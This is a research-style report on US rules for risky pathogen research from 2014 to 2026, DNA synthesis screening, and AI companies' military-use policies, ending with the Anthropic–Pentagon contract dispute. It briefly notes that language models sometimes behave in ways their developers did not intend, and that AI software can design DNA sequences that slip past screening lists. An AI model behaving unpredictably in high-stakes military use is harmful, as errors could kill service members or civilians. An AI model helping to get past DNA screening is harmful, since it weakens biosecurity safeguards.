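Meanwhile, the US government had begun to worry about accidents as well as misuse. In the summer of 2014, workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October, the White House paused new funding for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. This is a type of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced abilities. Francis Collins, then NIH director, later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them.

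The scientific dispute behind the pause has changed little since. Gillum and colleagues summarise both sides. Defenders of the research, such as the virologist Michael Imperiale, argue that under strict safety rules it can explain how viruses evolve and cause disease, and can help with vaccines. Critics, such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, argue that even strict precautions leave an unacceptable risk, and that scientists could get many of the same benefits from safer substitutes, such as less hazardous viruses. Virologists reply that a substitute often does not behave like the virus they need to understand. Both sides can be right about different experiments, which is why it matters so much how the rules define the research they cover.

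The term "gain of function" caused confusion because molecular biologists also use it for routine genetic techniques, most of which have nothing to do with pandemics. When the health department ended the pause in December 2017, its new framework therefore used a narrower category, enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. The category covered pathogens that were likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death, and whose transmissibility or virulence resulted from enhancement. Surveillance and vaccine work were exempt. If staff at a funding agency "reasonably anticipated" that a project would create, transfer or use such a pathogen, they sent the project to a department committee for review before funding.

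They sent very few projects. At the start of 2023, the department still counted only three reviewed projects, two of which continued the flu research by Kawaoka and Fouchier that had started the controversy. Three reviews in five years might mean that hardly anyone proposed dangerous work, or that most of it never reached the committee.

Two audits in January 2023 gave reasons to doubt the filter. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the framework gave officials no standard for deciding what was "reasonably anticipated". The health department's inspector general examined NIH's grants to EcoHealth Alliance, a US non-profit group that had passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research that included altering bat coronaviruses. The altered viruses were only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19, according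 to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). NIH staff had decided that the work was not likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, so they did not refer it and instead told EcoHealth to report quickly if an altered virus grew much better than the original. EcoHealth then submitted a progress report almost two years late.

The standard was poorly defined, but the main failure in the EcoHealth case was self-classification. NIH first classified a project it wanted to fund, then relied on the grantee to say whether that classification had been wrong.

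A dispute at Boston University in October 2022 exposed another gap in the definition. Researchers there put the spike protein of the Omicron variant into the original strain of the COVID-19 virus. In mice that are very vulnerable to the virus, the original strain killed every animal, Omicron killed none and the hybrid killed 80 percent. The university said the work had made the original virus less dangerous, while critics said it had made Omicron much more dangerous. Both statements fit the data, and the framework did not specify which parent strain to use as the baseline for an "enhancement". The university also said it had no duty to tell NIH in advance, because it had paid for the experiment itself and NIH grants had only helped to develop the tools.

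### Proposals for a wider net

The 2022 article *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* identified "substantial gaps" in the two US frameworks. In early 2023, the advisory board proposed closing several of them. It wanted the pandemic framework to cover any pathogen that an experiment might turn into a pandemic threat, even if the starting organism was mild. It also proposed dropping the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work and extending reviews for research of concern well beyond the 15 agents.

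A vague threshold matters more when the scope is wider, because many more people have to apply it. *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023), a comment on the plans from the think tank Institute for Progress, supported the board but suggested numerical thresholds for particular pathogens, such as how strongly a flu strain binds to the receptors on cells. The select agent rules already define a dangerous form of Newcastle disease virus, which infects poultry, partly by a score of 0.7 or more on a standard test of how badly it harms chicks. With a numerical threshold like this, two laboratories that measure the same virus should reach the same answer.

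However, a virus can be measured only after somebody has made it, and a funding agency has to decide before the experiment. The institute therefore suggested that a team of forecasters at NIH estimate the probability that a proposed experiment would cross a threshold. It also wanted institutions, not individual scientists, to be responsible for identifying risky work. The institute pointed out in its comment that research groups often do not follow the methods they propose for identifying it.

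### The two categories of May 2024

In May 2024, the White House combined the 2012, 2014 and 2017 policies into one, to take effect a year later. The new policy sorted research into two categories.

Category 1 replaced research of concern and kept its two-part test. It replaced the 15 agents with a much longer list, which included all select agents and the pathogens that require the strictest containment, and raised the number of experimental outcomes from seven to nine. A project that met both conditions still had to satisfy a version of the 2007 definition. The institution and its funding agency handled the review.

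Category 2 covered "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". The policy did not list starting organisms for this category, because the test was whether the result could be a pandemic threat. The agency's parent department also had to review these projects. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the new name replaced "gain of function" because the older term was somewhat vague. *Science* reported that the rules would send more studies to special review but were narrower than an earlier proposal that many scientists had feared.

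The H5N1 experiments would have fallen under Category 2 and gone to federal review before they were funded. It is less clear whether the horsepox work would have qualified. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that research on extinct pathogens would get the highest scrutiny, but Category 2 covered an extinct pathogen only if it had pandemic potential itself, and horsepox probably did not. As a private project in Canada, the horsepox work would have been outside the policy in any case.

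Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus and called it clearer and more specific than the old guidance in many ways. People who would have to apply it were much less satisfied at a two-day workshop that Gillum and colleagues held in October 2024 for 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants supported the policy's aims but said that key terms were undefined and the federal guidance was not detailed enough to use. One said that staff "literally don't know how to apply this", and another feared that two institutions would read the same rules in opposite ways. The participants came by invitation, so the workshop cannot show how common these views were. But scientists would ask these people whether an experiment was covered, so their confusion is evidence that the policy was unclear.

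### The executive order of May 2025

On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. It gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy. It also ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" by foreign entities in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries without adequate oversight. Other federally funded work of that kind had to stop until a new policy was ready.

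The order defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work on an infectious agent or toxin that makes it more able to cause disease or to spread. The work had to be capable of causing significant societal consequences and had to "seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes, which were nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. The main change was that the order dropped the list of 15 agents and covered every pathogen. The phrase "significant societal consequences" had to limit the scope in place of the list, but the order did not explain it.

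In *News & Announcements*, NIH first told everyone with an NIH award to search their own research by June 30 for projects that met the definition. NIH staff also reviewed the grants, and they soon disagreed with their leaders about how to read the order. According to NIH's account, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at its infectious disease institute identified projects that might meet the definition, then shortened the list to those they judged actually did. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, and NIH called their assessment inappropriate.

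The shortened list and the full list came from the same definition. Institute staff left experts to decide project by project whether it applied, while Memoli treated any plausible match as enough for a pause. Memoli's reading has some logic for a temporary measure, since a pause that waits for every review to finish protects nobody in the meantime. But it also meant that expert judgement, which the older policies had relied on, no longer limited which projects were paused.

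NIH suspended more than 40 awards, according to Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV. At least 22 of them concerned tuberculosis. In a letter to the White House, Memoli flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it is an unlikely candidate for a laboratory-made pandemic because it spreads slowly and drugs can usually cure it. Including tuberculosis research was an over-strict error caused by the definition. One of the seven outcomes is resistance to a useful drug, and researchers who want to keep tuberculosis drugs working have to study how the bacteria come to resist them. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, adds that some of the paused projects studied antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen.

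### The replacement of July 2026

The replacement for the 2024 policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, more than ten months after the order's deadline. The White House released it on July 28. The government describes the policy as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". The policy keeps the order's seven outcomes, with small changes, and explicitly adds mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.

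Under the earlier policies, dangerous work could go ahead with precautions. The new one divides it by likelihood:

- Federal agencies may not fund research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society.
- They may fund research that "could potentially" have such an outcome, but only after a new independent body has confirmed that it does not meet the definition of the banned kind.

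The boundary of the ban therefore depends on the difference between a substantial risk and a potential one. Under the policy, an outcome is potential if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not define "substantial risk". A footnote also directs reviewers to weigh the benefit of research that contributes to medical countermeasures, so deciding what is banned involves judging benefits as well as predicting outcomes. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the new test as centred on the potential consequences of research. This focus makes the test harder to evade by choosing an unlisted organism, but also harder to apply consistently.

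Scientists still classify their own work first. The lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal meets either definition, and an official at the institution must certify the application. Unlike the earlier policies, this one allows checks on scientists who answer no, and the independent body may audit a random selection of up to 25 percent of those answers each year. A laboratory can lose its federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, either for a false answer or for failing to recognise a dangerous result that nobody had expected. The penalty gives scientists a strong reason to report doubtful work, but also a reason to avoid whole subjects in which an unexpected result might end their careers.

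The new wording would cover the horsepox experiment more easily, because recreating an extinct agent now counts whether or not the agent is on a list. Reviewers would still have to decide whether the experiment could have serious consequences, which the policy defines to include harm from information. But the policy still would not apply to a Canadian university working for a private company. Institutions in the United States that take federal life-science money must report privately funded work of this kind once a year, but the government only encourages them to stop it. Institutions that take no such money have no duties under the policy.

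That limit is legal. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no overarching federal law governs laboratory safety and security with enforceable penalties. The select agent rules are a partial exception. An administration can attach almost any condition to its grants, but it needs Congress to regulate researchers it does not fund. The 2026 policy states that stopping all such research in the United States would require legislation.

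The policy leaves computer work largely unrestricted. It does not prohibit designing a dangerous agent with software unless a foreign entity of concern takes part, but it applies once a scientist proposes to make the agent. The Institute for Progress argued in 2023 that the government should restrict access to some biological design tools. For now, the White House has chosen to have a group of agencies monitor the field.

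The policy was not yet fully in operation in December. One clause gave agencies 120 days, until mid-November, to issue guidance for institutions, and another gave them 180 days, until mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspensions continue until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. A tuberculosis laboratory whose grant NIH paused in the summer of 2025 could therefore wait a year and a half to learn whether its work counted as dangerous under the definition.

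### What broad definitions cost

Many microbiologists accept oversight but reject a definition this wide. In July 2025, ASM (2025), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, wrote to the director of NIH on behalf of 40 organisations, objecting that the suspensions had stopped research "long recognized as essential to public health" and would hamper work on treatments and diagnostic tests. A year later, ASM (2026) objected to the new policy on similar grounds and expected its broad categories to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, said the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research into detecting, preventing and treating illness.

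ASM represents people whose grants are at stake, so it has an interest in narrow rules. But the tuberculosis suspensions support its case, and some of the critics do not object to strict oversight. Lipsitch, for example, has campaigned for tighter controls for more than a decade. In the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he says the policy's implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to chill all research on infectious disease.

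NIH can count the grants it suspends, but not the proposals that scientists decide not to write because they cannot tell whether an experiment is allowed. Campbell had similarly suggested that young scientists might not enter the field if they doubted they could publish their work and get credit for it.

The government's best answer is that the narrow definitions had already been tried for years. They did not cover the horsepox work, only three projects went to the pandemic review in five years, and an accident with an enhanced virus could do far more harm than delaying a grant. This is a good argument for reviewing more research but a weaker one for banning whole categories, because a review can let a harmless tuberculosis project go ahead. The 2026 policy allows for such a review, but so far the suspensions have come first.

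### Checking orders instead of experiments

DNA synthesis screening avoids much of this difficulty because nobody has to predict the result of an experiment. A laboratory that wants to build a virus from scratch usually has to buy the DNA, so the seller can check what is being ordered and who is ordering it. Like the select agent rules, screening controls access, but it applies to material that can be used to recreate an organism without a sample.

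Companies started screening orders for synthetic DNA on their own. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the practice to the poliovirus synthesis of 2002, after which private groups developed screening software for voluntary use. In April 2024, the White House made screening a condition of federal life-science funding. Researchers with federal grants were to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the rules. The May 2025 order called for a revision of this framework too.

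The new version came out on November 5, 2026, and will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. A certified supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The software looks for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier must also verify the customer, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under approved conditions.

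NIST will also test suppliers and their software by trying to get past their checks, so the government won't have to take a company's word that they work. No research policy since 2012 has had an equivalent test. The inspector general could say that EcoHealth's report was late, but nobody could send NIH a set of fake proposals with known answers and measure how many it misclassified.

Screening still needs a definition, because NIST has to maintain a list of sequences of concern and a method for recognising them. A list can miss a harmless relative of a dangerous virus, as the 2012 policy missed horsepox. AI software can now also design sequences that differ from those on any list, and NTI wants Congress to have NIST test screeners against such designs. Customer checks have limits too. They are much better suited to stopping a stranger with no laboratory than a respected scientist, even though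 the scientist's results might help such a stranger. Evans's laboratory was a legitimate buyer with a legitimate purpose, so a seller who verified both would have had little reason to refuse the order.

The larger gap is again jurisdiction, because the November policy binds only people who take federal research money. A privately funded laboratory or an individual can still buy from a supplier that screens nothing. Suppliers that serve both markets may choose to check everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. NTI notes that major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole market, which would also stop less careful rivals from undercutting them. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of DNA manufacturers signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's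 *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend screening to private customers, but neither had become law when NTI wrote in mid-November. A US law would not directly bind a foreign company that sells only to foreign buyers. Epstein and colleagues deal with American policy, while Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) also covers efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks rules for access to the US market could lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening without a treaty, because they would want to keep their American customers.

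## AI company rules on military use from 2018 to mid-2025

AI companies wrote the first rules on military use of their models. No law required them to, and a company could change its rules without anyone's approval. Some rules banned all military work, while others banned particular acts, such as developing weapons, or exempted customers the company had chosen.

### Project Maven and Google's 2018 principles

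The first big dispute was about software for finding objects in drone video. In April 2017 the deputy secretary of defense signed a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), which created a team to bring AI into military intelligence. The team's first task was to detect and classify objects in drone footage for the campaign against Islamic State, so analysts would have less video to watch.

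Google won part of the work that September, through a contractor called ECS Federal. When journalists revealed the deal in March 2018, a Google spokesperson said the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only", according to Fortune (2018). The Intercept (2018) described the aim as helping analysts interpret video from 1,100 drones to target bombing strikes better. Both descriptions could be accurate, since detecting a truck injures nobody, but the analyst who reviews the image may pass the truck's position to someone who bombs it.

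Several thousand employees signed an open letter that said "Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Executives had played down the contract as worth only $9 million, although the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. On June 1, 2018, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. The Intercept's sources said the company had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts. Project Maven continued without Google and led to the Maven Smart System, which US forces used in Iran.

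Later that month, Google published AI principles that listed four kinds of application it would not "design or deploy". Two of these mattered most for armed forces. The first was weapons and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury, and the second was technology for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". In the same document, Google said it would keep working with the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

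Google therefore never banned the military as a customer. Its weapons pledge was a kind of purpose test, but it differed from the Biological Weapons Convention's. A state breaks the Convention if it holds an agent for a hostile purpose, even if the agent has other uses. Google's pledge depended mainly on what the technology itself was for. That test works for a missile guidance system but is little help with a general-purpose model, whose principal purpose is never to injure people, even if one customer uses it for nothing else. The words "or implementation" could have covered that customer's use, but the principles did not define them.

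The word "directly" raised the same problem as in the 2007 definition of dual-use research of concern, because someone has to decide how many steps may separate the product from the harm. In Maven's case, a program found the object, an analyst reviewed it and a commander ordered the strike, so the wording alone doesn't settle whether the pledge ruled Maven out. The pledge also allowed a great deal of ordinary business. In December 2022, while it was still in force, Google became one of four suppliers on a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

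### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

OpenAI started with a much broader rule. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policies banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm", with examples including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On a plain reading, no army could use OpenAI's services, even for payroll. The new version prohibited using the service to "harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but it no longer mentioned "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed the deletion, which OpenAI had not announced.

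At first OpenAI said only that it wanted the policy to be clearer and more readable. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, argued that a principle like "Don't harm others" is broad but easy to grasp. The company then explained that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. According to Verdict, OpenAI said it had been unclear whether the word "military" in the old policy allowed such work.

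The DARPA project is a good example of the over-strict error. A sector ban forbids work because of who the customer is, even when the result would mostly protect civilians. OpenAI could have exempted defensive cybersecurity and kept the rest of the ban, but it deleted the phrase, which opened up most of an army's routine work.

Felix would not say whether the new ban on harm covered all military use, but he said that armed forces, like everyone else, could not use OpenAI's technology to hurt people, destroy property, or develop or use weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought the new wording put flexibility and legal compliance ahead of safety, since developing weapons is often lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, expected OpenAI to support military operations as long as the work did not involve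 weapons "narrowly defined". She called that position disingenuous because a weapon depends on the command system around it.

It is unclear how much military use the old ban prevented. In 2023 OpenAI declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban. Judging by some of the custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform, US military personnel seem to have been using them already to speed up paperwork.

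OpenAI has since reintroduced a restriction on military-related use in a different form. Its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, 2026, forbid use for national security, law enforcement or intelligence "without our review and approval". OpenAI can also grant exceptions to particular partners case by case.

### Anthropic's exceptions for government customers

Anthropic was making such exceptions in 2024. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had not banned military customers, but it did not allow users to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons". A separate clause against covertly tracking people also ruled out "battlefield management applications", which usually means software that shows commanders where forces are and helps direct them.

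The next version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), took effect on June 6, 2024, and made two changes that mattered to armed forces:

- The verbs in the weapons clause became "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute", so "utilize" disappeared.
- A new paragraph allowed Anthropic to sign contracts with certain governments that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities", if it judged the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate.

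The company's summary for users, Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), covered elections, biometric data and products for minors, but neither of these changes.

In a separate announcement that June, Anthropic described the first exceptions, which allowed selected agencies to use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Its examples were fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomats to act. Anthropic said its other restrictions remained, including those on "the design or use of weapons".

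By then, however, the policy's weapons clause no longer mentioned use, so the announcement and the policy stated different rules. The difference may not have mattered much, because another clause forbade facilitating "any act of violence" against people or property.

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* lists what the company considers before it loosens its terms for a government agency: whether its models suit the task, what the agency may legally do, what safeguards exist, how willing the agency is to keep talking to Anthropic, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under. A private company was therefore vetting parts of the government, unlike under the US select agent rules, where the government vets scientists.

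An exemption like this mostly governs who may use the model and does less to limit how the output is used. If an analyst locates a column of tanks in order to warn diplomats, the same information can be used for an air strike. The "battlefield management" clause raises a similar problem. Palantir's Maven Smart System appears to be a battlefield management application, so it is hard to see how Maven could have included Claude unless special terms set the clause aside.

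The exempted uses also grew. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, which it expected agencies to use for operational support and strategic planning as well as intelligence analysis (Washington Times, 2025). The terms for the Pentagon's platform partners, as described by the district court, permitted offensive cyber operations. The 2024 announcement had kept the ban on "malicious cyber operations", though a military would probably not consider its own operations malicious.

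### Meta opens Llama to US national security users

Meta moved directly from banning all military use to exempting customers it selected. It publishes the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, and its acceptable use policy banned uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage".

On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool designed to gather and process intelligence and answer questions on military subjects. Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy. The researchers did not specify in their paper whether ChatBIT had entered service.

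Three days later Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors that support them, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that America and other democracies would benefit if American open models did better than Chinese ones. Meta had probably started preparing the announcement before the Reuters report, although the timing suggests a response to it. Meta named more than a dozen corporate partners and is very unlikely to have recruited them all over a weekend.

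Meta kept the sector ban for everyone else, so whether Llama could be used for military purposes now depended largely on whose military was using it. An American intelligence officer could build a tool much like ChatBIT with Meta's permission. The ChatBIT episode also raised the question of whether a licence can bind people who have already downloaded a model.

### Google drops its pledges

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced its 2018 principles and removed the list of applications it would not pursue. In the new *AI Principles*, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and other measures to align its work with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The new principles do not mention weapons or surveillance.

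Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the company's reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that other bodies had since published common standards, and that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. They also wrote that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". The post did not mention the deleted pledges. When the news agency AFP asked about them, a spokesperson referred it back to the post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

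The first reason is partly persuasive, because a "principal purpose" test works badly for a general-purpose model. The argument about democratic leadership explains why Google might want to sell to the Pentagon, but not why it dropped its surveillance pledge. That pledge had ruled out only surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and a government committed to human rights should not need that kind of surveillance.

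The new principles also changed how Google decides what to develop. In 2018 it promised to go ahead with risky technology only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", but it excluded weapons and abusive surveillance whatever their benefits. Since 2025 Google has weighed benefits and risks in a similar way for everything it develops. US biology policy made a similar change from using lists to assessing risk in July 2026, but it lets an independent body audit scientists' own assessments, while Google's principles provide for no outside check.

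*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) argues that voluntary principles last only until they become inconvenient. Google's lasted more than six years, during which it won a large Pentagon contract without breaking them. Google dropped them when the market for military AI was growing quickly and its competitors had already loosened their rules. That fits Abiri's view, although Anthropic's later refusal to drop its bans is a counterexample, for which Abiri gives the company credit.

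### Shells for an artillery unit

Suppose an army wants a model to forecast how many shells an artillery unit will need and to schedule the trucks that deliver them. The model would not design a shell or choose a target. But without the deliveries the guns would stop firing, and the shells exist to kill people. The companies' rules give different answers:

| Rule | Operative words | Could the model schedule the shells? |
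|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, until January 2024 | "military and warfare" | No, and it could not schedule the unit's food either |
| OpenAI, from January 2024 | "develop or use weapons" | Unclear, since delivering a shell is neither developing nor firing it |
| Google, 2018 to February 2025 | "directly facilitate injury to people" | Probably, unless supplying a gun counts as directly helping it to injure |
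| Anthropic, from June 2024 | "distribute weapons, explosives" | No, on a literal reading, unless a government contract says otherwise |
| Meta, from November 2024 | "military, warfare", with an exception for US national security | Yes for the US Army, no for an army outside the exception |
| Google, since February 2025 | Benefits must "substantially outweigh" risks | Google decides |

Anthropic's answer may be unintentional. The company probably wrote that clause with arms dealers in mind, since it appears under a heading about exchanging illegal or highly regulated goods. The 2024 exception would not have covered the artillery unit, because ordering shells is not foreign intelligence analysis.

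OpenAI's old sector ban was the easiest rule to apply, because a supplier usually knows when its customer is a military, but it also blocked the largest number of harmless uses. A ban on specific acts allows uses such as supplying food, but someone has to decide where in the chain of contributions the prohibited act begins. Suchman's objection would move that point back towards logistics and command. But if every contribution counts, even running the payroll for gunners is prohibited, and the rule becomes a sector ban again. None of the published policies specified how far back the prohibition extends.

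The exemptions let a company and its customer settle this argument in private. A contract can specify that one army may use a model to schedule shell deliveries but not to select targets, which is more precise than any public policy is likely to be. But outsiders can't read the rule, and the customer has a say in writing it.

### Comparisons across companies

Kevin Klyman's 2024 paper *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* counted 127 distinct restrictions in the policies of 30 developers, and warned that this variety could fragment the rules along the AI supply chain. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) covered fewer companies in more detail. It checked the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, collected in November 2025, against 15 categories of rule.

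Anthropic's terms covered all 15 categories, OpenAI's 13, Google's ten, DeepSeek's eight and xAI's seven. All five companies prohibited illegal activity and incitement to violence. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had rules against developing or designing weapons, and only they restricted surveillance, censorship and law enforcement uses.

The method somewhat favours Anthropic and OpenAI, because Davidson and colleagues took their categories from those companies' terms. They started with Anthropic's, which were the most comprehensive. They found Google's terms scattered and hard to assemble, so an empty cell means only that they found no such rule. A company could still forbid a weapons project under a general ban on illegal activity, but that would do little to restrain an army, since most of its weapons work is legal. The comparison covers only public terms, which a government contract can override.

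It is harder to study why the companies loosened their rules, but there is some evidence that AI firms were never as reluctant to do defence work as the Maven protest suggested. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms of many sizes, then interviewed some of them. They generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer. Bowne concluded that the Pentagon's contracting rules were among the biggest obstacles to working with it, and that firms preferred contracts they could negotiate and adjust as the work went on.

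Bowne was serving in the US military at the time and wanted to help the Pentagon attract suppliers, which could have affected who agreed to take part and what they said. The study's participants ran businesses, whereas the Google protesters were mostly employees. If both groups described their views accurately, a company's public pledge could reflect what its staff would tolerate while its sales team sought a military contract.

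### The agreements of July 2025

By the summer of 2025 the largest developers were competing for government work. In August PYMNTS's *Anthropic Offers Claude to US Government Workers for $1* reported that Anthropic would charge each federal agency a dollar for a year of Claude, after OpenAI made a similar offer to the executive branch.

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The Pentagon had announced an agreement with OpenAI, with the same ceiling, in June. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend under each agreement, not a guaranteed amount.

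The four suppliers had very different public rules when they made these agreements. OpenAI's policy still forbade using its services to "develop or use weapons", and the company said that all work under its award had to comply with its usage policies. It gave healthcare for service members, procurement data and cyber defence as examples of such work. The Pentagon said in its notice that OpenAI would build prototypes for "warfighting" as well as for administration. The two statements are compatible only if much of warfighting involves neither developing nor using weapons, a question that OpenAI's 2024 policy rewrite had left open.

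Google had dropped its weapons and surveillance pledges five months earlier. xAI's public terms probably added few restrictions, since Davidson and colleagues found no rule on weapons development or surveillance in the version they collected that November.

Anthropic's general policy of June 2024 was still in force, but the Pentagon used Claude Gov under the looser partner terms, which kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had not published any training-based safeguards for military models. Abiri notes that even the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 was written for its general-access models, so the limits on military use were contractual. Within months of the July agreement, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to remove those limits.

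## The Anthropic and Pentagon negotiations, September 2025 to March 2026

The dispute began in September 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon started to discuss giving Claude more military users by putting it on GenAI.mil, the portal for unclassified work. The Pentagon said that Anthropic would first have to remove its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in one of the company's two lawsuits arising from the dispute, the Pentagon had never asked for this before.

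Those lawsuits made the negotiations unusually public because the government had to hand over emails, memos and sworn statements. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, which were mostly undisputed, and ruled for Anthropic. A month later, a federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon in the parallel case, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Because the two courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, the district court's account of who wrote what is safer to rely on than its conclusions about motive.

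Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's platform partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. While those bans applied, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance, approved Claude for sensitive unclassified work and signed the July 2025 agreement. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, the Pentagon did not object to the bans when it began using Claude Gov. This makes it harder to argue that the bans were unworkable, although a customer may reasonably accept a term for a limited deployment and reject it for a much larger one.

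### The January memorandum

The main negotiators were Under Secretary Emil Michael for the Pentagon and chief executive Dario Amodei for Anthropic. They exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its remaining restrictions but would not drop the two bans.

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials, in a memorandum on AI strategy, to put "any lawful use" language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". The order appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Hegseth as saying that military AI should operate "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications".

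The dispute predated the memorandum, since the Pentagon had asked Anthropic for the clause months earlier. But the memorandum probably made a compromise harder, because any exception for Anthropic would now depart from a department-wide order, and other suppliers could ask for the same exception. Axios reported in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* that the Pentagon was pressing Google, OpenAI and xAI to accept the same standard. A senior administration official claimed that one of the three had agreed and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic.

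### Anthropic's two arguments

Anthropic's case against lethal autonomous warfare was mainly about reliability. Language models make mistakes and sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend, and the risk grows when a model acts with little human supervision. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this work, given the possible consequences of an error. Anthropic gives the example of an error that contributes to the death of American service members or civilians. In an email on January 15, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". He added that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

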